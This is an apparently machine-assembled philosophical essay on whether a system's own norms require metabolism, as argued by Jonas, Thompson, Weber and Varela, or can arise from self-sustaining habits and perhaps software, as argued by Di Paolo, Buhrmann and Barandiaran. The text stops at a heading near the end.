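# Whether norms of a system's own require metabolism or can arise in software

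## What it means for a norm to be a system's own

A household thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools below a set temperature. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards higher concentrations of sugar and away from some poisons. People describe both in terms of good and bad, calling the room too cold or the chemical poisonous. The standard for "too cold" belongs to the owner, who can turn the dial down to 12 degrees and make the same room warm enough, leaving the thermostat neither better nor worse off. The standard for "poisonous" seems to be the bacterium's own, because a compound that breaks up its membrane is bad for it regardless of what anyone observes or decides.

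Philosophers of biology and cognitive scientists use the word "norm" for a standard by which something a system does, or something that happens to it, counts as good or bad, success or failure. Nobody needs to have formulated the standard as a rule, and it has no special connection with morals or manners. Unlike a law of nature, a norm is something a system can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to move up a sugar gradient, but, as Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) point out in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit. Where norms come from is still an open problem. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) notes that several current approaches to adaptive behaviour need a naturalistic account of norms, meaning one that is consistent with the natural sciences.

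### Derived and intrinsic norms

A norm is derived if a system has it only because someone else set it or reads it into the system. The thermostat's norm is derived, and so is a coffee machine's. Whether a coffee machine is broken depends on the designer's specifications and on what the user wants from it. A machine that no longer heats is useless in a kitchen but fine as a stage prop. Barandiaran and Egbert think all artefacts so far have had only derived norms.

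It can be sensible to ascribe a standard to a machine even if the standard isn't the machine's own. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. His reasons all concern the person describing the machine. She may be unable to observe its inner state, a full simulation may run far too slowly, or she may find a fault sooner by treating it as a false belief. But when she says a thermostat "wrongly believes" the room is warm, the standard that makes this a mistake comes from her description.

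An intrinsic norm comes from the system's own organisation. Barandiaran and Egbert describe an imaginary cell that bursts above 57 °C because its reactions speed up so much that waste cannot leave fast enough. The cell's chemistry fixes that limit, which would change if the reactions or their rates were different. The cell has no separate setting for the limit, and nobody adjusts it.

Organisms also rely on feedback, so feedback does not distinguish the two cases. Physiologists have often modelled the body on the thermostat, with a setpoint for each important variable. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* reports that many theorists now find this picture too narrow. It also reports that Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon, whose work founded the study of homeostasis, focused chiefly on the organism in which the feedback operates. Anyone looking for intrinsic norms has to do the same, because we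 can't tell from a setpoint alone whose standard it is.

Evolution offers another way to get norms without a designer. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account, a heart ought to pump because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. Barandiaran and Egbert prefer an organisational account, which bases the standard on how the organism works now rather than on its population's history. A protocell that a chemist has just assembled has no ancestors, so nothing yet counts as its proper functioning on the evolutionary account, though something could on the organisational one.

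### Closure and precariousness

The organisational account usually starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes makes the components that keep the network going, including the system's boundary. A living cell is the standard example. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and depends on other factories for its own presses and walls.

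Varela widened the idea in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). He defined a system as operationally closed when its processes form a network, depend recursively on one another for their generation and realisation, and together make up a unity recognisable in the domain where they exist. The definition does not mention molecules, and Varela applied it to the nervous and immune systems. Much of the later disagreement starts from this breadth.

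In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe a test for closure that is close to a laboratory procedure. (Enactivism is a school in cognitive science that explains the mind through the activity of a living, acting body.) An investigator interferes with one process and observes the effect on the others. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioner ends temperature regulation altogether. The working air conditioner is therefore an enabling condition of regulation, while a particular dial setting is not. The investigator draws an arrow for every enabling relation. A group of processes is operationally closed if each has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member.

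A cell meets the closure condition because its membrane keeps the catalysts together, which lets the metabolic reactions run, and those reactions produce the parts that repair the membrane. (Metabolism is the exchange of matter and energy by which a living body continually rebuilds its own parts.) A system with closure can still depend on things outside it. A plant needs sunlight to photosynthesise, but the sun would shine without plants, so the sun lies outside the loop.

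Closure alone, however, does not seem to be enough for a system to have norms of its own. A cellular automaton is a grid of simple units on a computer, each of which takes its next state from the states of others. When the grid settles into a steady pattern, every unit's state depends on the rest and the loop is closed, but it would be odd to say that anything could go well or badly for the grid. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add precariousness. A process is precarious when it would run down or stop without the support of the network it belongs to. Everything material decays eventually, so the test is whether the process would carry on if the network were removed but any outside support remained. A cell membrane falls apart without a metabolism to repair it, whereas a thermostat disconnected from its boiler can stay intact for years.

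In physics, a system is far from equilibrium when only a constant flow of energy or matter keeps it ordered. The rolling currents in a pan of hot water are an example, because they die away once the burner is off, whereas a stone needs no such flow to persist. A cell is also far from equilibrium, but unlike with the currents, its own activity helps maintain the flow it depends on.

### Three conditions for agency

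In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde combine these ideas in a definition of agency, the capacity to act rather than merely undergo events. They start from the everyday understanding of an agent as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. They draw three conditions from this and hold that a system must meet all three to be an agent.

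Individuality is the requirement that the system mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only for the person who works there. If every boundary depended on an observer in this way, the observer's own boundary would require another observer, and so on without end. A bacterium avoids this regress because its metabolism produces both the reaction network and the membrane around it.

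Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its activity, which is harder to pin down than it sounds. Supplying the energy cannot be the criterion, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and is still doing something. Statistical measures of influence do no better: apart from a split second at the start, a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look much the same to physics. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions under which the two affect each other. Then

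dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is some part of Q.

The first two lines treat system and environment alike. The third, which holds only for limited periods, breaks the symmetry because the system's own state changes some of the conditions of the exchange. A diver uses her leg muscles to go from standing on solid ground to falling freely. *E. coli* changes its conditions by changing how its flagella rotate, which switches it between running in a straight line and tumbling into a random new direction. It tends to keep running while the sugar concentration rises. The bacterium receives only a signal that grows stronger or weaker, but this is enough, without a map of the gradient, for its runs to carry it toward more sugar on average.

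Normativity requires the system to regulate the exchange according to norms that its own organisation generates. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases, and only one meets all three.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell |
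| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standard, even though the mother does the warming. An event can therefore be good or bad for a system by its own norms even when the system does nothing, so having norms is distinct from being an agent.

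According to *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), nutrients are good for a bacterium because they feed its self-production, and poisons are bad because they degrade its membrane or reaction network. Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that a bacterium's metabolic state often affects whether it follows a chemical gradient, contrary to what researchers assumed for decades. In some species, chemicals that excite the same sensors as a food but cannot be metabolised do not attract the cell, and blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the swimming towards that attractant only. In those species, metabolism itself links swimming to need. The example works less well for bacteria that swim towards anything that fits their receptors, because the comparison with a thermostat is then harder to dismiss.

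### From staying alive to doing better or worse

Self-production (autopoiesis) alone distinguishes only between existing and not existing. Thompson (2011) holds that bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them and more of it is better than less, but he denies that autopoiesis alone can ground that "better". He takes the missing ingredient, adaptivity, from Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005). An adaptive system regulates itself with respect to its viability conditions, the limits beyond which it loses its self-maintaining organisation, so it can respond to a worsening situation before it becomes fatal.

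Barandiaran and Egbert built a small mathematical model to show how such gradations could arise. It has two quantities: A, the concentration of the chemicals that make up a metabolism, and F, the concentration of food. A turns food into more A, the reaction also runs backwards, and A steadily decays. With their constants filled in, the equation is

dA/dt = ½FA² − 0.075A³ − A.

When F stays below about 1.09, A falls to zero from any starting point, because production cannot keep pace with decay. With F held at 1.4, A settles at 7.57 if it starts above roughly 1.76; if it starts lower, the metabolism dies out. Barandiaran and Egbert describe a precarious region between the viable states and the dead one, where the system is still running but will die unless food increases. Below that is a terminal region, where it is too late for any possible increase to save the system. For each point in the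 precarious region, they calculate the smallest steady rise in F that would save the system. Behaviour that tends to produce such a rise counts as following the norm.

Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reaction rates, but they did not write in 1.09 or 1.76 as a target, as an engineer writes in a setpoint. These thresholds follow from how production and decay interact. That makes it clearer what "the norms of its own organisation" could mean, but it does not give the simulation norms of its own. Di Paolo and Thompson remark that a model of an autonomous system is no more autonomous than a fluid dynamics model of a river is a river.

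### One kind of autonomy or several

Enactivists call a system autonomous, from the Greek for "self" and "law", when it is both operationally closed and precarious. The philosopher Barandiaran divides theories of autonomy into monist and pluralist ones. Monists recognise one basic kind of autonomy, usually the biological kind found in a metabolising cell. They allow for larger systems built out of living ones, such as a multicellular animal or an ant colony, but trace the larger system's norms back to that basic kind. Barandiaran's main example of monists is Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker. Pluralists recognise several kinds of autonomy, in cells, in behaviour and perhaps in social interaction, each with its own norms. For example, a backgammon player who throws away a winning position has failed at something, but not obviously in a way that harms her metabolism.

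Barandiaran is a pluralist about autonomy, and the 2009 definition of agency is compatible with pluralism. It requires a network of interdependent processes that would run down in isolation, but these processes may be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. On this definition, being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Each candidate for having its own norms still has to be closed and precarious at its own level. Pluralism also leaves open whether computers can have such norms, since one could hold that there are many kinds of autonomy and that all of them occur in living bodies.

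### The dispute

Hans Jonas and Evan Thompson developed the metabolic view, which holds that intrinsic norms require material self-production, because only a body that must keep rebuilding itself has anything to gain or lose. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran defend the habit view, which holds that a self-sustaining organisation of behaviour, such as a web of habits, has norms that are not reducible to metabolic ones. The two camps overlap, since Thompson wrote with Di Paolo that a body, understood as an autonomous system, need not consist only of biochemical or physiological processes. They still disagree over what has to be at stake before anything can count as good or bad for a system, and the choice between their views depends on three questions.

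Both views assume that self-maintenance yields norms. A sceptic can reply that a network without sugar will simply stop, and that "ought to find sugar" is the biologist's addition. This is David Hume's point that no description of what is the case entails what ought to be. *Living systems* directs its critique specifically at enactivists who give autopoiesis a central role. If the sceptic is right, the bacterium's norms are as derived as the thermostat's, and both views fail.

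Every animal with habits also has a metabolism, so it is hard to tell whether a habit's norms depend on one. A habit may have norms of its own and merely happen to occur in creatures with a metabolism, or its persistence may matter only because the creature's survival matters.

A programmer can easily write a variable that shrinks unless other parts of the program top it up. Di Paolo and Thompson doubt that this amounts to precariousness, which they regard as an unavoidable aspect of material things, not a function that one could specify and add. The computer reliably maintains the rule that makes the variable shrink. If their doubt is justified, a pattern in software could imitate the bacterium's situation in every detail without being at risk itself.

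## The case that only a metabolising being has needs

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Martin Heidegger, began his philosophy of the organism while serving as a soldier in the Second World War. *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism* quotes a letter from the front in which he told his wife that freedom was "a guiding concept for the interpretation of life". He meant a modest freedom that a bacterium has and a stone lacks, and he developed his case against purposes in machines from this idea.

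### Jonas's critique of cybernetics

In the 1940s, researchers in the new science of cybernetics tried to explain purpose in both animals and machines by feedback. The idea came partly from work on anti-aircraft guns, for which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published the idea in 1943 in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (teleology is explanation by purposes). By their definition, a homing torpedo behaves purposefully because it uses signals from its target to correct its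 course until it hits.

Jonas published his critique of cybernetics in 1953 and returned to it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He thought the definition confused two meanings of the word "end". A torpedo's course has an end in the sense of a place where it stops. The submarine's crew have an end in the sense of a goal, which is to sink the ship. The torpedo serves their purpose but has none of its own. The governor on a steam engine is a similar case. Two weights on a spindle swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve, which keeps the speed near a chosen value. If the mill owner removes the governor, the engine may race and the owner may lose money, but nothing has gone wrong for the governor.

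After distinguishing derived norms from intrinsic ones, Jonas argues that feedback leaves out appetite and fear. Feedback joins a sensor to a motor. Animals have both, but without appetite, a fox that sees a rabbit has no reason to run after it. A cybernetician can answer that hunger is just one more signal. Engineers can give a robot a battery gauge and a routine that sends it to the charger when the gauge is low.

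Jonas answers that appetite rests on need, and that a gauge does not give the robot a need. A feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, whereas an animal has to be active to exist. A fox that stops taking in food and oxygen soon ceases to be a fox, but if the robot never reaches the charger, it stays intact and will work again when someone plugs it in next year.

### Needful freedom

A stone remains the same stone by keeping the same material, but an organism cannot, because matter is always passing through it. Jonas calls the particles in a body at any moment "only temporary and passing contents", in a passage that Weber and Varela translate from the German in *Life after Kant* (2002). The organism keeps its identity through this exchange, and if it ever became only the sum of its matter, it would no longer be alive.

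Jonas calls this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free because its form does not depend on any particular piece of matter, but it is also needy because it must always have some matter and keep getting more. The freedom and the need are two descriptions of one fact, since an organism that can replace its matter lasts only if it does so.

Jonas distinguishes an organism from a petrol engine, which also takes in matter and gives off waste. Petrol passes through the engine without becoming part of it, and the cylinders and pistons stay where they are. Food does become part of the organism. The body that digests today's meal consists largely of earlier meals, so there is no permanent core that does the eating. Metabolism in this sense is the organism's way of existing, not just its fuel supply.

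In a 2011 essay, Thompson identifies three features of needful freedom. The organism counts as a self because it exists only through what it does. This self is precarious because it must constantly renew itself in a changing and difficult environment. Its renewal also divides events into those that help it continue and those that do not, and Thompson locates the norm in this division.

Jonas ascribes a purpose to organisms, which Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, describe as keeping up a process that the organism must carry out again and again and may always fail at. They point out that if the purpose were a final state, death would be the purpose of life. Nor is the purpose merely to last. A granite boulder lasts far longer than an organism, and Jonas remarked that if permanence had been what mattered, life should never have started.

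Jonas also thought that freedom comes in degrees. A plant takes in what it needs where it stands. An animal usually has to travel to its food, so it has to perceive the food from a distance, move towards it and keep wanting it on the way. Jonas therefore treats perception, movement and emotion as belonging together. Human beings can put still more distance between themselves and their immediate needs by making images and symbols. All of these freedoms remain needful, however, because each belongs to a form that cannot exist without matter.

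### From Kant to the living cell

For much of the twentieth century, biologists who spoke of purposes in organisms added that organisms only behave as if they had purposes. Weber and Varela trace this habit to a narrow reading of Immanuel Kant. In his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant held that we can't make sense of an organism without the idea of purpose, and he doubted that another Newton would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws. But he would not say whether the purpose belonged to the organism or to our way of thinking about it. Later readers assumed that the mechanism was real and the purpose was an illusion.

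Weber and Varela argue that purpose is a real feature of organisms. They think Jonas had the right philosophy but lacked a scientific theory of how matter could organise and produce itself, and that the theory of autopoiesis supplied one. The theory arose independently of Jonas's work and appeared at about the time he was fully developing his ideas. The argument was a change of position for Varela, because the original theory of autopoiesis was explicitly non-teleological.

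Weber and Varela find two kinds of purpose in a self-producing cell. The basic one is maintaining the cell's own identity. The second follows from the first. Because the cell has an identity to maintain, the things around it acquire a meaning, as something to approach or avoid. Weber and Varela therefore distinguish the cell's environment, the set of physical impacts on it, from its world, which is the environment as it bears on the cell's continued existence. Most of what happens in the environment is not part of the cell's world, because it makes no difference to the cell.

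*With Kant, Beyond Kant* counts enactivism among the naturalistic answers to Kant's problem and compares its strategy to Hegel's criticism of Kant. This naturalism is unusual because Weber and Varela want biology to take back value and subjectivity as features of its subject matter, rather than translate talk of purpose into neutral physical terms. They write that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". A sceptic who thinks that keeping oneself going never amounts to having a standard will dispute the word "inevitably".

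Weber and Varela apply autopoiesis to the single cell. They deny that a multicellular animal is itself a second-order autopoietic unit, because it does not construct itself on the same principles. They say an animal inherits its autonomy through the configuration of its "neural identity". So even in the founding paper of the metabolic view among enactivists, a dog is a single subject with a world not simply because of the chemistry of its cells, and this matters for the later dispute over habits.

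### How adaptivity adds better and worse

Weber and Varela's second kind of purpose goes beyond what autopoiesis can support. They say that a cell's world contains "a ubiquitous scale of value", but self-production, as Di Paolo argued in 2005, separates only existing from not existing. Take two bacteria, one surrounded by sugar and the other a few minutes from starvation. Both are still producing themselves, so both are equally autopoietic, and nothing in the definition of autopoiesis makes the second one worse off.

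Something can be bad for a cell before it is fatal only if the cell is sensitive to where its own state is heading. The ability to withstand disturbances is not enough. A cell might survive a disturbance because its organisation is robust, without registering the disturbance as a danger, and a thick wall can withstand disturbances too.

Adaptivity supplies this sensitivity. Let *d* be the distance between the organism's present state and the edge of *V*. At least near the edge, an adaptive system responds differently when *d* is shrinking than when it is growing, and its response to shrinking tends to make *d* grow again. The system need not represent *V* or *d*. A bacterium that tumbles when its sugar supply falls does something like this, provided that the tumbling is connected to the state of its metabolism.

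Work in synthetic chemistry indicates that the distinction is real. Thompson describes vesicles, tiny bubbles with a membrane, that produce their own boundary through reactions that speed themselves up and can repair it if it ruptures. They meet a minimal definition of autopoiesis, but they have no network of self-producing reactions inside, and hence no metabolism. They also do not adjust how they interact with their environment, which even the simplest microorganisms do. Thompson concludes that minimal autopoiesis is not enough for something to be recognisably alive.

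Autopoiesis therefore fixes what counts as failure for a system, and adaptivity makes some of the conditions short of failure better than others. A bacterium has both. The vesicle lacks adaptivity, because it has limits of its own but does not regulate with respect to them. A thermostat does regulate, but its owner sets its limits.

Adaptivity ranks states by whether they lead towards or away from the limits of what an organism can survive, so it cannot rank two states in which the organism is equally safe. Most of what people care about makes no difference to their safety. A backgammon player who throws away a winning position, for example, is no nearer to death. Jonas seems to have wanted an account that goes further, since he said that the question was not duration but "duration of what?", which adaptivity does not answer.

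### The argument in premises

Jonas, Weber and Varela, and Thompson do not set the argument out in steps. Put together, their case comes to this:

1. A living body lasts only by continually replacing its own matter.
2. What lasts is therefore a form, which the matter present at any moment carries only for a while.
3. The form lasts only while its own activity renews it, and that activity can fail.
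4. If something lasts only through its own activity, and can fail, then some conditions help it to go on and others threaten it. It has needs.
5. If it also responds to the approach of failure and acts to prevent it, then events can be better or worse for it, and its actions can succeed or fail, by a standard that nobody else set.
6. Nothing that keeps its parts is in this position, because the parts stay in existence whether or not it is active.
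7. So only metabolising bodies have needs and intrinsic norms. Machines have derived norms.

The argument uses material turnover in premises 1, 2 and 6. Premises 3, 4 and 5, which derive the norms, mention only a form that has to keep itself going and can fail to. Turnover is Jonas's reason for believing that organisms are in that situation and, in premise 6, that nothing else is. Someone could accept the first five premises, reject the sixth, and conclude that organisms are not the only things with intrinsic norms. Defenders of the habit view take roughly this position.

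Turnover is also not sufficient for norms. A candle flame consists of different matter from one second to the next, and it goes out if the process stops, so it satisfies the first three premises about as well as a cell does. Hverven and Netland report that Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran leave it open whether flames and tornadoes count as self-maintaining individuals. As far as anyone can tell, flames and tornadoes lack adaptive regulation. A flame that is running out of wax does not adjust to keep itself burning. If that is why flames have no norms, then they are excluded by premise 5, which does not mention matter.

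DNA raises the question of whether turnover is even necessary. Cells copy and repair their DNA, but they do not steadily break it down and rebuild it as they do most of their proteins. Jonas considered DNA in a brief appendix to the third essay of *The Phenomenon of Life*, which Dheur and Saupe discuss in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*. The natural reply is that turnover belongs to the organism as a whole and that a few long-lasting components don't matter. That seems reasonable, but it makes premise 6 less precise, because a defender then has to say how many parts a thing may keep before its existence stops depending on its activity.

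Dormancy is harder to accommodate. A dried tardigrade, a microscopic animal, shows no measurable metabolism, sometimes for years, and revives when it gets wet. While dry, it resembles the robot with the flat battery. A defender of Jonas can reply that the tardigrade is of a kind that metabolises, and that it reached its dried state by metabolising. This is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the simple claim that an organism must be active at every moment to exist.

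Thompson's examples of precariousness also suggest that it doesn't depend on the turnover of matter. A broken cell's contents diffuse into a molecular soup, an ant dies when someone takes it out of its colony, and a person may cease to flourish after losing a relationship. The person goes on metabolising, so the replacement of matter isn't what has become precarious in that case.

### Encounter or projection

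A critic can accept every chemical fact in the argument and still ask where the purpose came from, since needs can't be seen under a microscope. Jonas answered that "life can be known only by life", meaning that we recognise striving in other organisms because we have living bodies ourselves.

In *The Phenomenon of Life*, Hans Jonas supports this with a thought experiment about a god who is a perfect mathematician and knows the world only as extended matter in motion. This god could follow every particle into and out of an organism but would not recognise the organism as an individual centred on itself. Jonas argues that humans can recognise it because we are organisms ourselves.

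The philosopher Renaud Barbaras objected in 2010 that this amounts to projection. On his reading, Jonas first identifies life from the outside, as an exchange of matter, and then adds an inner side that he knows only from his own case. If the outside is only matter in motion, nothing about it justifies adding an inner side. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward complained in 2016 that Jonas was siding with anthropomorphism against modern science.

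Hverven and Netland defend Jonas with material that enactivists have rarely used. Against Villalobos and Ward, they cite his remark that science excluded purposes as a rule of method. Physicists decided to look only for efficient causes, the kind that push and pull, so their failure to find any other kind is not a discovery. This fairly answers the claim that science has disproved purpose but, as Hverven and Netland acknowledge, it gives no reason to think that bacteria have purposes.

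Jonas next argues that nobody can consistently deny that purposes exist, because a person who argues against them is trying to convince somebody, which is a purpose. At most this shows that humans have purposes. To extend the claim to other organisms, Jonas appeals to evolution. If humans descend from other animals and those from simpler organisms, it would be odd for purpose to have appeared from nowhere in a single species, and the burden of proof shifts to those who think it did.

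The appeal to continuity raises a problem about the first cells. They presumably came from chemistry that was not alive, so if purpose cannot appear suddenly within evolution, one may ask how it could appear suddenly at the start. Jonas called life an "ontological surprise". He contrasted organisms with waves, which he thought were nothing more than the smaller events that make them up. Thompson disagrees with him. If ordinary matter is as inert as Jonas supposed, Thompson argues, the origin of life becomes as mysterious as the relation between mind and body, leaving only dualism or panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is present in all matter.

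Thompson prefers to follow the French philosophers Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Gilbert Simondon, who hold that even a soap bubble is a whole that we can't explain by looking at each part separately. This narrows the gap between matter and life. On this account, the bacterium differs from the bubble because it adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings according to norms. The revision makes the view easier to believe, but it again makes the argument depend less on the replacement of matter and more on regulation.

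Hverven and Netland's most original argument is about how people come to see purpose in other creatures. It draws on *Organism and Freedom*, which Jonas wrote before *The Phenomenon of Life* but which publishers rejected and which appeared only in 2016. Jonas starts there from everyday encounters with living things. If we are not sure whether a lizard by the roadside is alive, we tickle it with a stalk of grass and see whether it moves. With a sapling, we wait a few days and see whether it grows. In a later essay, he denies that we learn about other minds by examining our own and reasoning by analogy, and says that even our knowledge of our own mind depends on acquaintance with others. On this reading, we first encounter a creature as alive and only later, by abstraction, describe it as bare matter, so we are not projecting life onto a moving shape.

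The textual case is good but not conclusive. A few pages after first mentioning the lizard, Jonas writes that we observe its motions but not its sensing, which we know only "from within". Hverven and Netland quote this passage as evidence against their own reading and concede that Jonas is ambiguous.

Even on the favourable reading, encounters support less of the argument than they seem to. They work best for lizards and worst for bacteria, which nobody encountered before there were microscopes. They can also mislead us, since a well-made mechanical lizard would twitch at the touch of a grass stalk. Hverven and Netland accept that we can make such mistakes but reply that closer scrutiny usually corrects them. With the mechanical lizard, closer scrutiny would mean opening it up, finding motors instead of tissue, and concluding that it had never been alive. Metabolism is then the test of whether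 the encounter was genuine, so the encounter cannot also be the evidence that metabolism brings purpose with it.

Hverven and Netland object that Jonas tends to grant purpose to other creatures in proportion to their likeness to us, treating an animal as a human being minus something and a plant as an animal minus something more. They observe that an eagle's flight is not a lesser version of walking. The objection applies with more force to systems that resemble no organism. If likeness to a human body is the measure, such systems will score badly whether or not they have norms.

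### Recent defences and revisions

Thompson's 2011 essay also concedes that an organism's norms are not entirely its own work. The philosopher Donn Welton had argued that a bacterium does not simply impose its standards on its surroundings, because the surroundings also draw it into certain rhythms and over time transform its internal processes and norms. Thompson agreed completely, but kept the interactional asymmetry from the 2009 definition of agency, since the environment does not typically modulate the exchange as the living being does. So an intrinsic norm can have outside influences in its history and still belong to the organism, as long as the organism's present activity sustains it.

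In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Kathryn Nave, a research fellow at the University of Edinburgh, renews Jonas's criticism of cybernetics. She criticises the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since 2005. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, the principle's central claim is that, to survive, a living system must consistently show the same "most likely" pattern of activity over time. New Books Network's summary presents this as an extension of feedback control, in which an organism tries to avoid inputs that conflict with what it expects. Nave argues that the framework is inadequate for living organisms because they are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism.

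The difference is easy to overlook because both sides talk about self-preservation. An engineer designing a feedback controller starts with an existing machine and a list of quantities to hold steady. An organism is continually building itself, and the quantities it has to hold steady may change as it does so. A caterpillar, for example, would never become a butterfly if it kept to its most likely pattern of activity.

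Radio and Podcast, a directory that carries a fuller copy of the same summary, describes Nave's alternative as a "bioenactivist" view in which the chemical and energetic constraints of having a metabolism are essential for understanding what organisms do. Nave contrasts it with the "sensor-guided movementism" of the free energy framework. Jonas's objection to the torpedo was similar, but Nave's conclusion is about explanation. Even if nobody can explain a bacterium's behaviour without its metabolism, some quite different system could have norms without a metabolism. The claim that *only* metabolising beings have norms therefore requires premise 6 as well as Nave's thesis.

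A proposal from December 2025 suggests that the simplest organisms may not have to track their own viability to follow a norm. An organism could instead use an existing gradient in its surroundings as a proxy for value, provided it does so in a genuinely self-directed way. This would help with a difficult case, bacteria that swim towards anything that fits their receptors, whether or not they can digest it. Their sensors would be tracking a proxy for food, and they would swim towards a useless chemical when that proxy was inaccurate.

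The proposal depends mostly on the condition about self-direction. A thermostat uses the bending of a metal strip as a proxy for the comfort of a room, but this does not give it a norm. Defenders of the metabolic view can say that the bacterium's use of sugar is self-directed because its metabolism builds and powers the whole apparatus. If they do, the proposal relaxes what an organism has to detect but still requires metabolism.

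### What the view implies for software

On the metabolic view, present-day software has no needs. A running program uses electricity as an engine uses petrol, and the electricity does not become part of the chip. When the program stops, the processor and memory remain, and a copy on disk can usually start again. By premise 6, a program with a variable that it must keep topping up is in the same position as the robot with the flat battery. A more detailed simulation of a cell wouldn't have needs either, because the computer running it still wouldn't rebuild itself out of what it takes in.

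On this view, an artificial being could have needs, because Jonas's condition concerns how a thing persists, whatever its origin. If chemists gave their vesicles a working metabolism and the means to regulate it, the vesicles would have needs. So would a robot whose body actually decayed and rebuilt itself from material it had to find. Robots that only acquire habits do not qualify, because their motors and circuits last without those habits.

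The argument also doesn't limit what a machine can do. The torpedo in Jonas's example hits the ship, and a machine could solve any problem that people set it and still have no stake in the solution. An article on Big Think uses Jonas's distinction between life and non-life to cast doubt on forecasts of superintelligence, on the grounds that only living systems indisputably display intelligence. That claim is different from Jonas's, and his premises do not support it.

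Jonas's own premises can be used to defend software. He held that an organism is a form and not its matter. A cell's atoms survive when it dies, just as the chip survives when a program ends, so the chip's survival cannot by itself show that nothing was lost. If the relevant thing in the computer is a pattern, the pattern may well be gone.

A defender has to find the difference instead in what each form does for the material that carries it. A cell's organisation makes the enzymes and membrane that the cell needs to exist. A program runs on hardware that a factory produced and a technician repairs, and the program does nothing to keep that hardware in existence. On this reading, turnover matters because it makes the upkeep the organism's own work. This argument is better than the one about parts that stay put, but it is also more open to rival accounts, because a form might conceivably maintain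 what it depends on without manufacturing any matter.

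## The case that self-sustaining habits have norms of their own

A habit can plausibly maintain what it depends on without building a body. Someone who plays the cello every morning strengthens the coordination of ear, hand and bow that lets her play the next day. If she stops for long enough, the coordination fades. In *Sensorimotor Life*, Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran (2017) argue that such patterns can have norms that metabolism does not determine. To make this case, they and their allies have to show that the standards of behaviour differ from those of the body, and explain where the standards of behaviour come from.

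### Where bodily and behavioural norms diverge

If every intrinsic norm came from metabolism, an action with no bearing on survival could not succeed or fail by the agent's own standard. Barandiaran thinks there are many counterexamples. Suppose an experimenter artificially makes a man thirsty when his body already has enough water. The man reaches for a glass and knocks it over. His attempt to drink has failed by his own standard, although the water would have done nothing for his metabolism.

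A defender of the metabolic view can reply that thirst is one of the ways a body maintains its water level, and that the experimenter has triggered it at the wrong moment. Knocking over the glass still counts as a failure because drinking usually serves the body. So the example shows that an action can be subject to a norm when the body has no matching need, but the norm is still easy to trace to metabolism.

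Backgammon's link to survival is much less direct. Games exercise the mind and bring company, and perhaps animals that enjoy such things live longer. At best, this explains why people play, but not why leaving a piece exposed was a bad move. However, the rules determine what counts as losing, and the player did not make them, so backgammon may only show that people adopt norms from one another. Surfing, another of Barandiaran's examples, is less open to this doubt because falling off the board counts as a failure without anyone having to make a rule.

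Barandiaran also mentions a person who deliberately takes a strategic risk and dies as a result. This example separates the norms of habits from those of metabolism only if the person took the risk for the sake of something other than survival, because a gamble can be sensible by the metabolic standard and still turn out badly. A starving fox that crosses thin ice towards food, for instance, has made no mistake if it would have died by staying put. Barandiaran's example of a person who learns how to end their own life does separate the two kinds of norm. A defender of Jonas can call this a breakdown of the organism, but then has to say by what standard the person acted competently.

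The best evidence may come from Ivo Kohler's studies of people who wore goggles that distorted their vision. The wearers misjudged where things were and had to relearn how to reach and walk. No external rule made their clumsiness a failure, and *The Enactive Approach to Habits* (Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese, 2019) cites Di Paolo's point that it put them in no direct metabolic danger. Clumsiness would be dangerous in the wild, so the norm can still be traced to survival, but the wearers regained their coordination when their survival was not at stake.

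These cases support a weaker conclusion than independence from metabolism. Di Paolo wrote in 2005 that habits "work within the boundaries of metabolic viability but are underdetermined by it". A person has to eat, for example, but many ways of getting and eating food serve the body equally well, and people stick to the one they are used to. But a coin toss can also settle a choice that metabolism leaves open, and nobody would call its result a norm. Defenders of the habit view therefore need to explain what makes one of the options better.

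### How a habit sustains itself

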